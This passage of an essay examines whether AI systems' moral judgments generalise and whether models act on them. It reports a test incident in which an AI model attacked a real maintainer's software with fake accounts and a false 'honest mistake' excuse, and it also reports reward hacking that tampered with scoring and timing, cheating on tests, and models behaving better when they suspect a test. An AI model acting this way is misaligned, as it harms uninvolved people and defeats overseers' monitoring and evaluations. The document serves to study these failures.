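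Peter de Blanc studied a more extreme version of the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent has a goal that refers to things in its model of the world, then replaces the model with a better one in which those things don't appear. De Blanc's proposal was to match the states of the new model to states of the old one, so that actions lead from state to state in as similar a way as possible. Each new state s′ then gets the value

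U_new(s′) = Σ φ(s | s′) U_old(s),

where φ(s | s′) is how strongly s′ matches the old state s. For example, suppose an agent thinks that a corridor has four squares, worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, and learns that it has five. The ends match the ends, and the new middle square matches the two old middle squares equally, so it is worth 1.5.

That seems sensible for corridors, but the method preserves how the world behaves, not necessarily what made the old states valuable. Carlsmith raises the same worry about an AI system that refuses to lie. If the system's picture of the world changes as much as physics did between Newton and quantum mechanics, its concept of lying may no longer apply to the same actions.

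People have dealt with problems like this by deliberately extending their concepts. A dying person's heart, breathing and brain used to stop at nearly the same time, so nobody needed to say which of them determined death. Then ventilators began to keep some patients' hearts and lungs working after their brains had permanently stopped. More careful measurement couldn't show whether these patients were dead in the old sense. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed a definition based on the brain, and many countries have since adopted some version of it.

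An AI system could leave such decisions to people, as long as it can identify when one is needed. Dillion and colleagues found that models predicted fairly well which scenarios would confuse people and how much people would disagree, but were bad at predicting their own errors. So a model might refer the toy car case to people but not the ice cream case. How the system describes the options also has a lot of influence on what people decide.

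Byrnes mentions a more radical possibility, which he calls a cop-out. Developers could give AI systems social and moral drives that people are happy with, and then accept whatever the systems come to value. People already do something similar when they leave the future to the next generation. He doesn't think current training methods produce such drives by default.

### When the system supplies the new cases

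People invented ventilators, ice cream and electric toy cars, and so created the cases that their old standards couldn't settle. Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift. Most species face a new situation when something outside them changes, such as the climate. A few slowly alter their own surroundings, for instance by digging holes that change the soil. People do it much faster because they come up with ideas, keep the good ones and build on them. An AI system that could do the same would keep giving itself options that its developers had never considered.

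This is hard to prepare for. Developers who expect a colder climate can test a machine in the cold, but they can't test a system on inventions it hasn't made yet. The new cases also won't be a random sample. People develop what they enjoy, so a lot of their effort goes into products like ice cream, where enjoyment is no longer a good sign of benefit. Byrnes thinks cultures tend to drift in this direction, even though individuals often resist. An AI system that followed its own evaluator would likewise develop the options the evaluator overrates, as happens in any search guided by a score.

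Researchers disagree about whether current models provide evidence on this. Byrnes thought the good behaviour of the models available when he wrote was little evidence about systems that can build on their own judgments, because those models couldn't yet do so. A commenter expected abilities to grow gradually, which would let developers fix each generation's problems before building the next. Carlsmith thinks an AI model's good and bad behaviour in new situations should both count as evidence, and points out that people often treat the bad behaviour as a warning but ignore the good.

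Carlsmith is right that good behaviour is some evidence, but most of that evidence comes from situations that people created. Byrnes's description of the models is also dated, now that AI systems produce large amounts of research mathematics. But mathematics is a very weak test of his worry about values, because a new theorem doesn't change what makes a proof correct. A new medicine or a new kind of companion can change what people want and how they live. A proper test would have to follow a system's judgments through several rounds of such changes.

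### How human-like do safe motives have to be?

If concepts learned from old cases rarely match people's exactly, an AI system's idea of welfare will probably differ from theirs at least a little. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems will have alien motives, and that these would be fatal in a superintelligent system because the world that best satisfied its goals would contain nothing that people value.

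Carlsmith accepts this about a system that reshapes the whole future to suit its goals. He thinks developers should instead build systems that follow instructions and refuse certain actions, such as deceiving people or seizing power. He argues that these systems can have somewhat alien motives and still be safe.

Carlsmith compares an AI system's concepts, such as honesty, to an image classifier's concept of a cat. Altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person can fool the classifier, but its concept is still good enough to label most new photographs correctly. Finding the most cat-like image possible would require a far more accurate concept. Refusing to lie is more like labelling, because the system only has to recognise which actions are lies and reject them. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some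 other cases. Two people's ideas of honesty may also differ in bizarre cases, but that doesn't usually stop anyone from trusting both of them.

How often the system lies depends on how it chooses its actions. Suppose it has 10,000 to choose from, and ten of them are lies that schmonesty wrongly permits. If the system chooses for reasons unrelated to lying, it will pick one of the ten about once in a thousand times. But if lying would help with its task, those ten may be the most effective actions that schmonesty permits, and the system will pick one nearly every time.

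Carlsmith counts this as one of the main difficulties, but notes that it affects human concepts too. A system with a perfectly human idea of honesty could also look for ways to take over the world without technically lying. Still, a stranger concept probably has more gaps, and people are less likely to guess where they are. Carlsmith is optimistic mainly about systems of intermediate ability, whose options developers can still restrict. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in systems smarter than people.

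The argument is also weaker for welfare than for honesty. A system can rule out dishonest options and then choose among the rest on other grounds. But ranking a thousand plans by how much good they would do, and recommending the top one, is much closer to searching for the most cat-like image.

### Disagreeing about facts and about welfare

When people disagree about a new invention, they may disagree about what it will do or about what is good for people, and the two disagreements can sound the same. Byrnes worries about virtual friends, AI characters that people chat with for company. One provider, Character.ai, claimed to be serving 20,000 queries a second, and he expects later versions with expressive faces and voices to compete with human friendship.

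Some people may oppose virtual friends because they expect users to end up lonelier, while others may expect users to be happier. This is a disagreement about facts, and a long enough trial could settle most of it.

Suppose the trial finds that users are happier, see fewer people and would make the same choice again. Some people would call that a success, while others would say that the users have lost something valuable without realising it. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether welfare consists in pleasure, in getting what one wants, or in having certain good things, such as friendship and knowledge, whether or not one enjoys them. A good human friend provides all three, so what people wrote about friends before virtual ones existed gives a model little help in deciding which account is right. A virtual friend may provide pleasure and be exactly what the user wants without providing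 friendship.

A simple way to tell whether people disagree about results or about what counts as welfare is to have them all assume the same results and judge again. Two biologists who disagree about whether to destroy an unfamiliar virus will probably agree once they learn that it causes a super-plague. But people who disagree about virtual friends may still disagree after learning everything about them. An AI evaluator can reasonably give one verdict on the virus. For virtual friends, it would be more useful to report the expected results, explain what each account of welfare implies, and leave the choice to the people who will live with the consequences.

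## Do AI systems act on the judgments they give?

An AI system could correctly judge which plans are harmful and still carry out a harmful one. The action premise, that a system acts on its own judgments, rules this out, but the way AI systems are trained only partly supports that premise. Developers train language models to answer questions about conduct and reward answers that people approve of. They also train the models to complete tasks, such as repairing a program, and often reward little besides success.

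Training on questions corrects what a model says it should do in a given situation, and training on tasks corrects what it does there when it has a job to finish. Unless some of the training compares the two, a model can do very well at both while its answers and actions differ. It may have learned one habit for conversations and another for work, without hiding anything.

Training a model on tasks can also make its judgment less accurate. Suppose a model is scored only on whether it finishes each task, and it encounters 100 tempting shortcuts, of which 10 are acceptable. If it judges accurately and takes only the acceptable ones, it finishes 10 tasks that way, but if it finds an excuse for every shortcut, it finishes 100, so training reinforces making excuses. Developers do penalise unacceptable shortcuts, but only when they detect them.

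### An attack on a stranger's software

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measured how well several models could hack. Each had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

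UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst run, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, then made fake accounts to press for its acceptance. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that when another developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to put the malicious part back. The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

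During the run, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas" invented for the exercise. Lying to an invented character in a hacking exercise is not a serious wrong, so perhaps the model's values were fine and it was mistaken about the facts, like the evaluator that misjudged how drivers would adapt to new junctions.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation on behalf of AISI. A long task produces more text than a model can process at once, so the software running it periodically replaces the older text with a summary. The researchers went back to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and edited the summary. They first removed misleading words such as "persona", then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the internet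 was real. In some replays they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the internet. In others they stopped and asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

When given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. But the clarifications didn't change how often it attacked. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 replays, though the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing one. If the true rate had fallen to 90%, 25 out of 25 would still happen about 7% of the time, so a small fall is possible but a large one is unlikely.

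The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays, which is alarming, but the direct order had a large effect, whereas learning that a stranger would be hurt had made no visible difference. Orders are a poor substitute for judgment when a system is producing something new, because people can only forbid what they have thought of.

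Other models behaved like Mythos 5. In the main comparison of seven models, six often attacked in replays where they also answered that attacking would harm real people, while Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. But when the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly acted against their answers. Asking about harm may prompt a model to say that there is some. Since the maintainer was real in every replay, these experiments can't show whether the models would have approved an attack on a legitimate target.

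### Finding an excuse

A model that attacks despite its own stated judgment may have weighed the harm and gone ahead, or it may never have considered the harm. Both seem to happen. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacks in the replays included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, while in the rest the model didn't use the judgment it had available.

When Mythos 5 did address the question, it often concluded that it was allowed to go ahead. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. Another was that the date was in 2026, though that was the correct year.

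In one of the rarer arguments, Mythos 5 reasoned that the designers of a responsible exercise would never direct anyone to attack a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be a stranger. The moral premise is correct, and a person could use it to conclude that the attack was not part of the exercise. Mythos 5 instead assumed that the attack was part of the exercise, and so used a familiar standard as a reason to go ahead.

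All the bad arguments the researchers found were for carrying on. Less capable Anthropic models gave fewer of them, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The longer Mythos 5 worked on the task, the more likely it also was to answer that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. The researchers call it "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the cause is training that rewards finishing tasks, as in the example of the 100 shortcuts. Their evidence for that cause is indirect, because they had no access to the details of Anthropic's training.

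Anthropic largely agrees. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) attributes this incident and three others partly to motivated reasoning and partly to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In its October assessment, Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). Anthropic also rated the incident about as serious as an earlier one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software index.

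Excuses also make a system harder to supervise. Developers often have a second model read an AI system's reasoning and report anything suspicious. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in one of the other incidents, because the reasoning made the actions look legitimate. Even a monitor with excellent values can approve an attack if it relies on the system's account of the facts.

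### Did later models improve?

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, the same researchers had an AI system write 100 simulated hacking challenges in which a model could attack someone outside the task. They ran each of eight models through the challenges at least twice. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, as a share of its runs, and the main reason found in its reasoning when it didn't.

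| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for not doing so |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
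| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two rows have the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it judged an attack to be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly couldn't see how to carry one out. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's motives might well attack, and OpenAI's two later models did.

Opus 4.8's 8% is probably too low, since it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs. Even so, the gap between it and Mythos 5 is striking, because tests in Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanied Mythos 5, had rated the two models' behaviour as roughly comparable.

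Opus 5 attacked in 1% of the new challenges and wrote in one of them that such an attack was "categorically out of scope and not something I will do". Yet it often continued the attack in replays of the original incident. One difference is that the plan was already under way in the replays, whereas Opus 5 had to start one in the new challenges. XenoSpectrum's account of the October analyses likewise reports that recognising harm early made attacks less common, but that models almost never stopped once they had begun. If so, a judgment has the most effect before work starts, which is a problem for long projects whose harms become clear only halfway through.

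Anthropic's newer models clearly did better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they detected a test of their conduct. The possibility of such a test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in those of the later Anthropic models.

The trend has continued since. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's examination of its models' internal states. Awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 43% of the audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic's written constitution for Claude asks it to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, so a model that behaves better under test has another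 gap between principle and conduct. cheema objects that the company doesn't report how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

GPT-6 Astra's 32% may instead overstate how often it would attack real people, because in 89% of its runs it correctly concluded that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting attacks made under that belief as evidence. Mythos 5 also maintained that its target was simulated, but the target was real.

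### Cheating on ordinary programming tasks

Doubts about what was real complicate all of these results, but not an earlier set of cases. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 had exploited scoring flaws in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. The rate was below 1% on a broader set of software tasks. It was probably higher on the research tasks in part because they let the model see the scoring code.

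In one task, o3 had to make a program run faster. It searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring code had already worked out, and returned that. It also interfered with the timing so that the program appeared much faster than it was. When METR asked whether this was what the user wanted, o3 said that it wasn't. AlphaEvolve's programs also exploited flaws in scoring, but they couldn't judge whether they should, whereas o3 acted against a criterion it could apply correctly.

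Later tests found much higher rates in harsher conditions. For *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. On one version, built from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time. On a set of simpler puzzles, a strict instruction to stop and report the contradiction cut its cheating rate to about 1%, though METR had found that similar instructions hardly affected o3. These rates depend so much on the task and the wording of the instructions that no single rate measures a model's general tendency to cheat.

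### Making the judgment part of the act

If the problem is that training never compares j with π, developers can try to make the model consult its judgment before it acts. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts a response, criticises the draft against a written principle, rewrites it, and then trains on the revised version. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to recall the relevant principles and reason about them before it responds.

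In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) measured the second method's effect on *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information that the user needs. They taught o3 and the smaller o4-mini a short set of principles against such actions, then tested both models in 26 kinds of situation unlike those in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

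That is roughly a thirtyfold reduction, and it carried over to unfamiliar situations, as the argument requires. The effect was also much better than the local one OpenAI got from documents about well-behaved AI. Training on descriptions of good conduct seems to help less than training on the step from a principle to an action.

After the training, however, the models mentioned more often that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered the models' reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were being tested than if they didn't. Some of the thirtyfold reduction is therefore probably due to the models behaving better when they think they are being tested. A few serious failures also remained.

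A model that consults principles can still reason badly about them, as Mythos 5 did when it used a sound moral rule to argue that its victim was fake. One precaution is to let an action go ahead only if a separate copy of the model, with no task to finish, approves it. In the AISI replays, most models consistently answered that the attack would do harm, which is some reason to think this could work. But the copy should see the original evidence, because its judgment depends on who describes the case, as in Byrnes's example of the super-plague. In the real incident, the summary that Mythos 5 wrote for itself already called the maintainer a persona, and a copy that had read only that summary would have had nothing to object to.

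### Values or good manners?

When Mythos 5 answers that an attack would harm a real person, it shows that it can predict the attack's effects and how people would regard them, but not that it cares. These cases support Soares's warning not to read much into good answers to moral dilemmas. A model can learn which answers people approve of, just as an employee learns a code of conduct for an exam.

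Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without feeling any pull against doing it. Externalists think this is possible, while internalists don't. If the internalists are right, a model that feels no pull is only reporting what other people call wrong. On either view, we can't tell from a model's words alone whether its judgment influences what it does.

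A model that acts against its stated judgments may still mean them, just as people break promises they sincerely believe they should keep. But if a judgment has some influence, the model's conduct should shift as the case against an action gets stronger. Mythos 5's answers shifted as the researchers added clarifications, but its attacks didn't, though it attacked so consistently that a weak influence might not have shown up. Opus 5.5 gave the same answers and didn't attack. A model that cared about its judgments would do this, but so would one that cared about passing tests. To tell which explanation is right, researchers need situations that the model believes are real, and these become harder to create as models get better at spotting tests.

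A developer who wants to know whether a system can *recognise* harm can learn a lot by asking it. That may be enough for a system that only advises people, because a person decides what to do with the advice, but it is not enough for an agent that works alone for days.

None of these cases depended on a novel artifact. The route Mythos 5 took surprised its testers, and o3's tricks with the scoring code were ingenious, but people have long condemned sabotage, false identities and cheating, and the models usually judged them correctly when asked. The gap between judgment and action therefore appears even in very familiar cases, where the other premises are strongest.

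Novelty could widen the gap between a system's judgments and its actions by making excuses harder to refute. AISI's researchers could dismiss Mythos 5's arguments because they knew what an ordinary programmer's project looks like. A new kind of plan would have no ordinary case for comparison, so a system could justify going ahead with a reason that nobody had grounds to reject. Researchers could test this by giving a model a familiar way and a new way to do the same harm, then comparing how often its actions contradict its stated judgment in each case.
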